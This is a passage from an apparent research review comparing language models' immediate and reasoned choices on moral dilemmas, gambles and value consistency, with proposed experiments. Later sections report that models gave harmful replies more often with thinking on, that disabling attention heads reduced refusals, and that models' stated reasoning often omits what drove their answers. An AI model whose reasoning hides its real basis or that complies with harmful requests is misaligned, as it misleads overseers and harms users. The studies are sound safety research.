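| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.536 | 0.459 | 0.379 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.973 | 0.515 | 0.457 | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.954 | 0.794 | 0.160 | 0.207 |

The figure for Qwen2.5-72B suggests that larger models use a larger share of their ability. But each model judged itself, and Qwen2.5-72B could write up to 2,048 tokens per reply, while the others were limited to 512.

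With 32 tries, Llama nearly always produced at least one reply that scored 1, so its risk of 0.470 is roughly the share of its replies that lost to the reference. Even a judge that tossed a coin would produce a risk of about 0.5, because the average score would be 0.5 and the best of 32 would almost always be 1. The real judges were more consistent than that. When Llama judged the same reply five times, its verdicts agreed at 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the measure depends heavily on the number of tries. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama's risk was necessarily 0 with one try and rose to 0.158 with two and 0.479 with 64.

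Unlike $G$, rational value risk has a counterpart to $q^*$, the best of the sampled answers. The risk therefore can't be negative, and Qian and He can separate it from the error that remains even in the best answer. This resembles the split between the amortization gap and the approximation gap. On a set of recent competition problems, GPT-5.2's best answers fell 0.150 short of a perfect score, and its average answer fell another 0.360 short. For Llama-3.1-8B the two figures were 0.883 and 0.114, so even its best answers were rarely right.

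However, the risk compares the best answer with the average answer in the same mode, so it doesn't measure the difference between immediate and deliberated answers. If a model always picks A immediately and always picks B after reasoning, $G$ is 1, but the risk is zero in each mode because all the answers in that mode are the same. If a model picks A half the time in both modes and the judge scores only A as good, $G$ is zero, but the risk is about 0.5.

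Letting the model judge itself is also circular. The judging prompt allows only a one-letter reply (A, B, or T for a tie), so the score is itself an immediate answer. If the model gives promises too much weight when it answers in one pass, it will do the same when it scores.

Qian and He varied the length of the reasoning only on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Tülu-3-8B had a risk of 0.080 with no reasoning, 0.456 with a limit of 64 tokens and 0.107 with a limit of 2,048. They conclude that longer reasoning improves rationality with diminishing returns. This fits the fall from 0.456 to 0.107 but not the low risk with no reasoning. One possible explanation is that the risk is low whenever a model's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If a few tokens of reasoning let the model solve a problem occasionally, its best score rises to 1 while its average barely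 changes, so the risk increases even though the model has improved.

A later version of Qian and He's paper appears to avoid this by comparing mathematics answers with the correct one, a fix that isn't possible for the letter. Its figures for those tasks equal the error rate. For example, the figure for Tülu-3-8B on GSM8K is 0.139, compared with 0.123 in the earlier version.

### Four predictions and how to test them

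A researcher can test the shortcut proposal without deciding which answer is better. If the proposal is right, the gap $G$ should be larger on rare questions and on questions that need more steps, and it should shrink after distillation. Answers should also settle as reasoning gets longer.

The flu network did worst on the kinds of patients it rarely encountered, and its errors were biased towards the answer for common patients. A language model's immediate answers should show the same pattern on rare questions. Larger gaps on unusual dilemmas wouldn't be enough to show this, since unusual dilemmas may also be harder. A better experiment would control how often the model encounters each kind of dilemma.

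A researcher could invent a courier service that must decide whether to deliver sealed letters, and have a small model reason through thousands of cases. She would then train one copy of the model to give the reasoned answers directly, using a mix in which 90% of the letters help the recipient and 10% do harm. A second copy would get the opposite mix. She would test both copies on the same new cases, so difficulty couldn't explain a difference between them. The first copy should have a larger gap on harmful letters and lean towards delivering them, while the second should have a larger gap on helpful letters and lean towards holding them back. The deliberated answers should stay about the same in both copies. If they don't, the training has changed more than the immediate answers.

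Suppose a model picks "the son recovers" over "the son gets worse" 95% of the time, both immediately and after deliberation. The researcher then offers two actions whose effects pass through one, two, four or eight links before they reach the son, with each link depending on the one before, as in the problem of the rearranged cups. If the model can follow the links only by writing them down, its immediate answers should fall from 95% towards 50% as the number of links grows, while its deliberated answers stay near 95%. The gap should be smaller in a control version of the same length that lists eight separate considerations, which the network can weigh in parallel. Because the model prefers the same outcome either way, the researcher could fairly call a gap in this experiment an error.

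The length of a model's chain of thought may reflect how contested a dilemma is instead of how many steps it needs, so using length to measure the steps in existing dilemmas would be easier but possibly misleading. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models wrote longer chains for questions on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The correlation between chain length and the time people took to answer never exceeded 0.25.

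Distillation, which here means training a model to give its deliberated answers directly, should shrink the gap on the training questions. That alone would show very little, because training a model to give a particular answer usually makes it give that answer. A more informative test uses dilemmas the model did not train on and compares it with a control copy trained on its own immediate answers. The researcher also has to check which distribution of answers moved, because the two modes share weights and the gap could close if the deliberated answers drifted towards the immediate ones.

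The training answers should be individual samples, because majority votes would teach the model to always answer B. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the gap would then reverse direction and grow from 0.3 to 0.4.

**Settling.** If a chain of thought is a search that gradually closes in on an answer, each additional stretch of reasoning should change the answer less. The researcher could limit the reasoning to 0, 64, 128 tokens and so on, and measure the distance between the answer distributions at successive limits. A chain cut off mid-sentence may produce an odd answer, so she should also ask the model for complete arguments of different lengths.

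*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that a chain tends to concentrate probability on one answer as it goes on. But different chains can settle on different answers. If 40 chains out of 100 settle on delivering the letter and the other 60 on destroying it, the model as a whole is still divided. To test whether the reasoning approaches a common answer, the researcher could start half the chains with a paragraph in favour of delivering the letter and half with a paragraph in favour of destroying it. If the reasoning is a search for one best answer, the two groups' answers should become more similar as the chains get longer. If the first group still ends with delivering the letter and the second with destroying it after thousands of tokens, the opening paragraph has determined the answer.

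## What experiments found when models chose with and without reasoning

Most published experiments on this subject ask a model the same questions with reasoning off and with reasoning on. They show how often the model's answer changes, and several also show whether its choices are more consistent with one another after it reasons. None of them was designed to test the shortcut proposal, and none controlled how often each kind of question appeared in the model's training data.

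### How often moral verdicts change

Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, ranging from trolley problems to harmless taboos and pandemic triage. For each scenario, a model chose one of two verdicts and named the ethical theory behind it from a list of six. In at least three quarters of the answers, the models named either utilitarianism, which judges acts by their outcomes, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Madur then compared the majority of three immediate answers with the majority of three deliberated ones.

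| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Switching on reasoning changed a model's verdict on an average of 5% of the scenarios, while two different models answering immediately disagreed on about 10%.

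Some of these flips are probably chance. Within a single mode, the three verdicts differed on up to seven scenarios. Even if reasoning had no effect, comparing two sets of verdicts would produce up to about five flips on average. The single flips for Claude and Gemini could therefore be chance, and GPT-5.5's six are borderline. DeepSeek and Qwen probably did change on a few scenarios, but Madur ran both at temperature zero, where a very slight shift in probability can look like a complete reversal.

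In every model, the named theory changed more often than the verdict. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the decision. But the theory labels were also less stable than the verdicts when the mode stayed the same, varying across the three samples on four to 22 scenarios. A label with six possible values has more room to vary than a verdict with two, so the difference may have little to do with reasoning. No model moved towards one theory by a statistically significant amount.

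Most flips occurred on scenarios where the models' immediate verdicts had differed. On the 79 scenarios where all five models gave the same immediate verdict, reasoning flipped only four verdicts, about 1% of the verdicts there. The other 21 flips were on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, about 20% of the verdicts there. Those scenarios included torture to find a ticking bomb, gene editing of embryos, and variants of the case in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley.

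This pattern fits the shortcut proposal if the disputed scenarios take more working out than the others. A weak initial preference in the disputed scenarios would explain the pattern equally well, since a small push would then be enough to change the majority. Many of the other scenarios are textbook cases, and Madur points out that a model may have memorized the usual answers.

Reasoning also seemed to bring the models closer together on the disputed scenarios. Of the ten possible pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed before reasoning and 6.7 after it (p = 0.026), but the difference is not significant after correcting for the 20 or so comparisons in the study. Madur also chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in instant mode, so even random changes of answer would tend to increase agreement on them and reduce it elsewhere. In four of the 79 scenarios where the models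 had all agreed, one model dissented after reasoning. Across all 100 scenarios, the share of pairs that agreed rose only from about 90% to about 91.5%.

### Reasoning before the decision or after it

Decisions changed much more in an experiment built on a single dilemma. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of a case in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five people and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The researchers prompted the model either to think step by step and then decide, or to decide and then give its reasons. In the second condition, its decision was an immediate answer.

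Half of the cases had groups of unequal size. Averaged over dozens of models, the larger group survived 64.1% of the time when the models decided first and 79.2% of the time when they reasoned first. The rise was between 13.8 and 17.3 percentage points whether the groups differed in age, gender, fitness or status.

This is better evidence of a real change than a count of flips, because chance differences between samples would mostly cancel out in an average over so many cases. Real shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out, so the average gap per question must have been at least 0.15 and could have been larger.

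The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before deciding than when they explained a decision afterward. This seems at odds with their decisions, because they saved more people when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues used a separate model to sort the stated reasons into 16 kinds, half consequentialist (about outcomes) and half deontological (about duties). They then scored the reasons from −1, for entirely about duties, to +1, for entirely about outcomes. Reasoning written before the decision averaged 0.052, and explanations written after it averaged 0.230.

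Part of the puzzle comes from the classification, which counts "treat every life as equal" as a reason of duty. If every life counts equally, five lives outweigh one, and models that used this reason more also saved the larger group more often. The reasons in a chain of thought were also more closely related to the decisions than the later explanations were, as we would expect if some of those explanations justified a choice already made.

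Two versions of Qwen3 in the experiment can run with thinking on or off. Turning it on moved their scores towards outcomes, from −0.23 to −0.01 for one and from −0.04 to 0.13 for the other, so deliberation does not generally pull models towards duty. Both settings involved written reasoning before the decision, because the prompt asked for it even with thinking off, but the same network gave different kinds of reasons in each. The decisions barely changed, since both versions already saved the larger group more than 90% of the time.

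Samway and colleagues suggest that models deciding before they reason may rely on patterns from training, such as associations with demographic groups, instead of working through the case. This is close to the shortcut proposal. The difference could also come from position bias. Each pairing appears in both orders, for instance one person against five and five against one, so a model that always saved the first group would score about 0.5. If reasoning made models less likely to pick a group for its position, the score would rise even if group size influenced their choices no more than before.

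### Short choices and long arguments

Other evidence comes from models that write at length without making a decision. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied ten small open models from five families, half before alignment training and half after. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The dataset links each action to some of 301 values, including honesty and privacy. Nair and Wang rated the values with a method designed for players in team games, in which a value gained points when a model chose an action linked to that value.

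For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected their strongest values, so a value that appeared early counted as a strong preference. The resulting ratings correlated only weakly with those from the short answers, however many arguments the models wrote, and alignment training improved the correlation only modestly.

This mismatch may not reflect a large gap between immediate and deliberated answers, because the study compares two different measurements, one that infers values from decisions and one that infers them from the order of a list. A person might choose to confront the friend for the sake of honesty and still open an essay on the subject with the value of friendship. Some of the mismatch is also noise. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers from each model, OLMo-7B's answers ordered the values inconsistently,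 so they could hardly have matched its short answers.

Even the long answers did not agree well with each other. On the everyday dilemmas, the ratings from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to the ratings from 5. We would expect this pattern from a search that gradually settles on an answer, but longer lists could also produce it without any search, because they give each value more chances to appear, which makes its average position more reliable.

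### Thinking modes that aren't comparable

Experiments on commercial models rely on the providers' reasoning settings, which work differently from one company to another. Madur tried to use the lightest reasoning setting each provider offered. For Claude, this allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, though the model used an average of 33, or a sentence or two. Madur compared "none" with "medium" for GPT-5.5, and "minimal" with "low" for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at "minimal", so its answers at that setting weren't strictly immediate. Madur couldn't use the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro because it doesn't allow a setting below "low".

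Claude's and Gemini's flip rates of 1% are therefore weak evidence that their moral verdicts would stay the same after long deliberation. One rate compares no reasoning with hardly any, and the other compares a little reasoning with somewhat more. Among the other three models, the flip rate rose with the length of the reasoning chain, from 6% to 8% to 9%, but three models from three companies can't establish a trend.

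Reasoning settings also vary between studies. In the coherence experiments described below, one group compared "none" with "high", and another compared each provider's lowest and highest settings. "GPT with reasoning" may therefore refer to many times as much computation in one study as in another.

Some researchers compare a model trained to reason with a separate model trained for conversation, which is riskier than switching reasoning on and off in the same model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measured a quality it calls "warm restraint" both ways. In 11 models with a switch, reasoning had no clear effect, raising the score by an average of 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.57). Comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models showed drops of 1.9 to 2.7, which almost certainly reflect other differences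 between the models.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally more decisive and consistent than conversational ones when choosing between risky prospects. The leading reasoning models also changed their choices less when they had to estimate the odds from a sample of past outcomes instead of reading them in the question. Reasoning may well explain these differences, but so may the training that produced each kind of model.

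### Whether better options win more often

If immediate answers are approximations of deliberated ones, reasoning should remove some of their errors and make a model's choices more consistent. Madur ran a small test of this with ten of his dilemmas, each written in three versions that differed in details such as a person's nationality, religion or age. Across all five models, the verdict changed between versions in nine of 50 cases without reasoning and in five of 50 with it. No model became less consistent with reasoning. These numbers are small, and not every such difference is a mistake, because one of the details was a criminal record, which some people consider morally relevant.

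Ajayi and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took 100 statements about the world and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time, to form a ladder from worst to best. A hypothetical ladder might run from a village well with muddy water to one with clean water all year round. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of each ladder, and the researchers kept only those that passed.

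They paired each of the seven steps with the same 30 outside statements and recorded how often the model chose the step. If $p_t$ is the win rate at step $t$, a model with coherent preferences should satisfy

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

because a better well should never lose to a given rival more often than a worse one does. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. The table shows the share that never fell, and the share with a statistically significant trend across the steps.

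| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant trend, off | Significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

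The GPT-5.4 models became much more coherent with reasoning. Nano with reasoning was more coherent than the standard model without it, which led Ajayi and colleagues to suggest that reasoning matters more for coherence than size does. Nemotron and Opus improved only slightly, and GLM became less coherent.

This test can identify errors without assuming that deliberated answers are better, because the models share a standard for what counts as a mistake in both modes. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one at least 94% of the time, with or without reasoning. A model that prefers the clean well to the muddy one, but picks the muddy one more often when each is paired with the same alternative, contradicts its own ranking.

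However, the score also rewards flat curves. If a model never chooses any of the seven steps over some rival, its win rate is zero at every step, so the curve never falls. The share of curves with a significant trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on, which suggests that more of the curves were flat. Opus had the best score in the table, and Ajayi and colleagues report that its average curves were notably flat. A flat curve can be coherent, since some rivals may be better than even the best well, but it doesn't show that the model distinguished between the steps.

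Flat curves can explain only part of Nano's improvement. With reasoning on, 58.2% of its curves never fell and 76.8% had a significant trend, so at least 35% must have had both properties. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% had both. At least 9.7 points of the improvement therefore came from curves that really rose. By the same calculation, the gains for Mini and the standard model could in principle consist entirely of flat curves.

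Noise is another difficulty. Suppose a model's true win rates were 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, a perfectly coherent set. With 20 independent trials per step, the observed rates would drop from one step to the next at least once more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should reduce the problem, but they don't report what score a coherent model with some randomness would get. Reasoning could also raise the score merely by making answers more decisive, pushing win rates towards 0 or 1.

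Reasoning helped least where the models were least coherent. The standard GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Religion had only one ladder, so its score rose from about two curves in 30 to three. Mini showed a similar contrast with more data, gaining 28 points on global politics and seven on personal freedom.

Ajayi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning uses existing values rather than creating new ones. Under the shortcut proposal, the errors on religion would not be part of the amortization gap, because the slow computation makes them too. That interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a few ladders.

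### Choosing a gamble and putting a price on it

The gamble experiment described earlier tested for a different kind of incoherence, between four models' choices and the prices they named. Each of its 28 main pairs had a safer bet, with a good chance of a modest sum, and a riskier bet, with a small chance of a larger one. The author registered the plan before collecting the data, and no answers were lost to refusals, but the work was published as a forum post and has not been peer reviewed.

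Let $c$ be the probability that the model chooses the safer bet, and $v$ the probability that it puts the higher price on the safer bet. A choice and a pair of prices drawn independently will conflict at the rate

$$I = c(1-v) + (1-c)v$$

Suppose a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. Then $I$ is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. Part of this is sampling noise, but at least $|c-v|$, or 45%, would remain however the answers were paired.

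| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and prices conflict | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Unavoidable part | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

All four models became more consistent, Claude Opus 4.7 the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points, and the unavoidable part fell by 7.1. So about 60% of the improvement came from less random variation in the answers, and about 40% came from choices and prices moving closer together.

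In most of the remaining conflicts, the model chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. These conflicts were still about four times as common as the reverse at the lowest setting and almost five times as common at the highest. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, whereas naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of those experiments in their training data.

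The models were seldom inconsistent in the eight checks where one gamble was better in every respect, so a general inability to compare gambles is unlikely to be the cause. Visible answers were on average about ten times as long at the highest setting, but length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Gemini also became more consistent, even though its visible answers were slightly shorter (it did use hidden reasoning tokens).

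Madur found that the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four models, still allows some reasoning. The comparison is therefore between less reasoning and more, which if anything would make the difference smaller than in a comparison with answers given without reasoning.

### Risk, fear and position

We can't tell from the numbers for choices and prices which of them reasoning changed, but a study of simpler gambles offers a clue. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four conditions that economists use to define rational choice under risk. One of them, transitivity, rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Models from different families and of different sizes satisfied the conditions more often with thinking enabled.

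With thinking on, Qwen3-4B also behaved almost exactly as if it were maximizing *expected value*, which is the size of a prize times the chance of winning it. Given a choice between a sure \$5 and a 10% chance of \$100, someone maximizing expected value takes the gamble, because it is worth \$10 on average. When the researchers varied the amounts, the model's choices switched sharply where the gamble and the sure sum had equal expected value. The model showed little of the loss aversion that people show, though it strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds.

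If reasoning leads a model to calculate expected values, its choices and its prices will tend to agree because both come from the same calculation. That would make the model more coherent, but it wouldn't show that the model's immediate answers were failed attempts at the calculation, since they might have expressed a dislike of risk.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides some evidence for such a dislike. Twelve models chose between investments by answering with a single token, given only each investment's expected return and how much that return varies. Every model was risk averse, but the degree differed between companies. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably preferred an investment that was better on one measure and no worse on the other.

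This is hard to reconcile with Tak and colleagues' conclusion that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality. The difference may come from the tests. Comparing two investments described by two numbers each is easy, and a shortcut could handle it well but fail on more complex questions. The models' weakness in the investment study was sensitivity to how the options were presented. How strongly a model favoured an option could change when that option was moved to another position, or when a third option was added that was clearly worse than one of the others.

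Prompts can also easily change the choices models make after reasoning. When Tak and colleagues prompted a model to adopt a state of mild fear, it never gambled, whatever the odds. They found that reasoning can make models more responsive to this kind of steering, because the model can write a justification for the assigned emotion. The steered models satisfied the rationality conditions only slightly less often than before steering, so a model's choices after reasoning can be coherent even when a line in the prompt determines its attitude to risk.

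The chain of thought doesn't always determine the choice, either. In one case from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Qwen3-4B generated reasoning in favor of taking \$14 immediately, then chose the later payment.

### Correcting an error or just changing the answer

The experiments on moral verdicts, trolley cases, ladders and gambles all compared modes within a single set of weights, so differences between models can't explain their main results. Madur also kept the prompt the same. Samway and colleagues changed the order of the instructions, and Ajayi and colleagues added an invitation to reason, so the wording itself may have affected the results of those two studies. Testing the longer prompt with an empty chain of thought would have measured that effect, but neither study reports such a test.

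The experiments generally found that reasoning changed only a minority of choices, and that these changes increased coherence more often than they reduced it. The clearest exception is GLM-4.5, which became less coherent on the ladders.

The shortcut proposal needs more than this, because it treats the difference between the two answers as an error in the immediate one. Nano's results on the ladders are the best support, because many of its immediate choices conflicted with a ranking it endorsed in both modes, and reasoning removed some of those conflicts. The trolley results also fit, because the models favoured the larger group in both modes but more weakly when they decided first, as we would expect if the immediate answer were a rough copy of the deliberated one. The gambles provide weaker support, since most of the improvement there was a reduction in noise. Madur's flips are little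 evidence either way, because they have no clear direction and there is no standard for calling one verdict an error.

An immediate preference can also come from training rather than deliberation. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to choose investments according to a level of risk aversion they had picked in advance, and its choices closely matched that level. Such a preference doesn't approximate a conclusion the model would have reached by reasoning, so if the model later reasoned its way to maximizing expected value, the gap between its two answers would reflect two different attitudes to risk.

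A researcher could separate these possibilities for gambles by making the expected value harder to calculate without changing it much. A 10% chance of \$400 and a 23% chance of \$174 both have an expected value of about \$40, but the second multiplication is harder. Suppose a model chooses between each gamble and a sure \$20, and takes the gamble both times after reasoning. If its immediate answers are rough attempts at expected value, they should be reliable for the first gamble and less so for the second. If they instead reflect a dislike of risk, the model should be more willing to take the second gamble, because it is safer.

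## Other reasons a deliberated answer can differ

A learned dislike of risk is one of several alternatives to the shortcut proposal. Suppose a model chooses to deliver the dying man's letter when it answers immediately, but chooses to destroy it after writing three paragraphs of reasoning. The answer may not have depended on the reasoning, the model may have no real preference between the options, or the reasoning may have led it away from a sound first choice.

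### When the reasoning doesn't decide the answer

The shortcut proposal assumes that the chain of thought produces the deliberated answer. But the final pass also takes the question as input, so the answer could come from the question alone. The immediate and deliberated answers might still differ in that case, because several hundred extra words of input can shift the probabilities regardless of the reasoning they contain.

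*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes a test in which Qwen3-4B, in the role of a heroin user, chose between a sum today and a larger sum later. The researchers searched for the larger sum at which its choice would switch. Offered \$47 today or \$924 in 160 days, the model wrote that it would prefer the \$47 and chose it. At \$925 it wrote nearly the same argument for the \$47, then chose to wait. It is surprising that the answer changed when the argument barely did. The one-dollar difference is not surprising, because the search closes in on the switching point wherever it lies. A few examples like this can't show how often a model's answer changes without a matching change in its argument.

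Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, measured how often a stated step affects the answer. They gave models lists of made-up facts and asked questions that required following two to six of them in turn, with the model writing down each intermediate result. For each step, they also ran a version with one fact changed so that the step had a different result. In the original run, they then replaced the network's internal activity at the words stating that step with the activity from the changed run, without changing the text. If the model was using the step, its final answer should switch to the one the changed step implies.

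In Qwen3-4B, this replacement switched the answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for a replacement at a random place. The usual test, editing the written step itself, switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the usual test overstates how much models depend on their stated steps. Some of the difference may come from the new method, though, since even replacing the activity at the original fact in the prompt switched the answer only 83% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, and its switch rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones.

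The written steps usually mattered in the larger model, at least for problems that are hard to solve without them. The choice about the letter may need far fewer steps, which would make it easier for the final pass to reach an answer without using them.

A chain can also omit what determined the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it reasons, then removed them and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Some of the concepts whose removal lowered the probability never appeared in the written reasoning. According to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that rely on a hint in the prompt mention doing so less than 20% of the time.

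To test the letter case, a researcher could take one chain that argues for delivering the letter, $c_A$, and one that argues for destroying it, $c_B$, and make the model answer after each. The effect of the argument is

$$p_\theta(A \mid x', c_A) - p_\theta(A \mid x', c_B)$$

which is near 1 if the chain decides the answer and near 0 if it makes no difference. An irrelevant chain of the same length would show how much the answer moves merely because there is more text. The shortcut proposal needs the first effect to be large, since otherwise the deliberated answer isn't a product of the deliberation. A large effect wouldn't prove the proposal, however, because a model might go along with any argument in its input.

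### Reasoning about values without acting on them

A model's reasoning could influence its reply without being fully reflected in it. For example, the model might write that the son's feelings matter most and then advise the nurse to deliver the letter anyway. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses the term *pseudo-deliberation* for reasoning that appears principled but does not bring the model's behaviour into line with its stated values.

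They collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each one, a model rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security and achievement. The model also wrote two separate replies to the user, one directly and one after four steps of reasoning. An automated judge then identified the values each reply supported. The table shows how well the replies matched the ratings on about 500 of the requests, where 1 is a perfect match.

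| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning reduced the match in three models and improved it in one. The changes are small. Rakshit and colleagues also measured the distance between ratings and replies as

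$$D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{10} |v_k - a_k|$$

where $v_k$ is the model's rating of value $k$ and $a_k$ is the judge's label for the reply, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. Over the full set of requests, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.1685 without reasoning and 0.1785 with it. Multiplying by 20 gives 3.37 and 3.57 steps on the rating scale, so reasoning added about one step, on one value, in every five requests.

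GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It more often kept security and concern for others in general. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training may favour replies that sound safe and socially acceptable. But people who deliberate well also raise considerations and then set them aside. The nurse might think about her own reputation and rightly decide that it shouldn't count.

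The models also seem to have given their ratings without reasoning first, so the ratings are immediate answers too. A model whose view changed during reasoning would then appear to have acted against its values. Asking for a second set of ratings after reasoning would help. If the reasoned reply matches the second ratings, the model has arrived at a different view. If the reply departs from both sets of ratings and from the conclusion of the model's own chain of thought, pseudo-deliberation is the better description.

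Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch. Rewriting GPT-4o's direct replies raised its score from 0.451 to 0.577, while revising its reasoning and generating new replies raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. This suggests that the mismatch arises between the reasoning and the reply. However, the rewriting system used the same kind of automated labels that later scored it. The two repairs were much closer in blind comparisons by people, who chose the rewritten reply as the better match 65% of the time and the reply based on revised reasoning 60% of the time, excluding ties.

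### Separate habits in the same weights

Developers often train direct and reasoned answers on different material. For direct answers, they might mainly use short conversations that people have rated, and for reasoned answers, mainly maths and programming problems with checkable solutions. Markers in the input show whether a reasoning section is present, so the model can learn different habits for each case.

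Responses to harmful requests may be an example. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, gave such requests to four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and had another model score the replies for harmfulness. The share of replies that counted as harmful was higher with thinking on in every model, ranging from 14% to 23%, compared with 7% to 15% with thinking off. The largest rise was in Qwen3-32B, from 7.6% to 23.1%. The chains of thought tended to be about fulfilling the request in detail and contained little about the reasons for refusing.

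Evidence suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in a single pass does recognize the harm. Yan and colleagues could clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones using Qwen3-4B's internal activity, whether thinking was on or off. The two modes differed in what the model did next. With thinking off, the input has an empty space where the reasoning would have gone, and a signal distinguishing refusal from compliance appeared there. Some of the network's *attention heads*, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, focused on this space, and disabling them reduced refusals more than disabling randomly chosen heads did.

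This complicates the use of an empty chain as a control. If a model has learned to respond to an empty chain in a particular way, forcing it to answer after one both removes the reasoning and triggers that learned response.

Yan and colleagues also found that training on reasoning can affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. They trained eight open models on maths problems and measured the change in the rate of harmful replies. Grade-school word problems with worked solutions raised the rate by about five percentage points on average, and two other sets raised it by about one point each. Results varied widely. The word problems raised the rate by 14 points in Mixtral-8x7B but hardly changed it in Qwen3-30B. The average rate also hardly changed when models were trained on the same kind of input with answers that only copied text from it, which suggests that the reasoning caused the increase,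 rather than the look of a maths problem.

The style of reasoning also mattered. When the researchers rewrote worked solutions to include habits such as looking for easy confirmation of a first idea, all eight models gave harmful replies more often. Removing those habits lowered the rate in five of the eight. A developer could therefore change how a model reasons about promises without including any promises in the training data.

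A faulty shortcut should fail mainly on rare questions and those that need many steps. If the modes have separate habits, their answers can differ even on simple, familiar kinds of question, and the change should appear as soon as the reasoning section opens. The results on harmful requests seem to fit separate habits better, since the models could already recognize the harm without reasoning.

### Choices forced on an indifferent model

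When a model with no preference has to answer "A" or "B", its choice may depend on different things in the two modes. An immediate answer might depend on a familiar word in one of the options, while a deliberated answer might depend on whichever consideration happens to come first in the chain of thought. Suppose a model has no preference on 40 of 100 dilemmas, and its picks on those 40 in one mode are unrelated to its picks in the other. The picks will differ on about 20 dilemmas, so a researcher would report a flip rate of 20% even though no preference had changed.

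*Mind the Gap* shows how much the permitted answers can affect a measurement of this kind. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two ways for each of 24 models. One ranking came from the values the model endorsed when comparing them in pairs, and the other from the actions it chose in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

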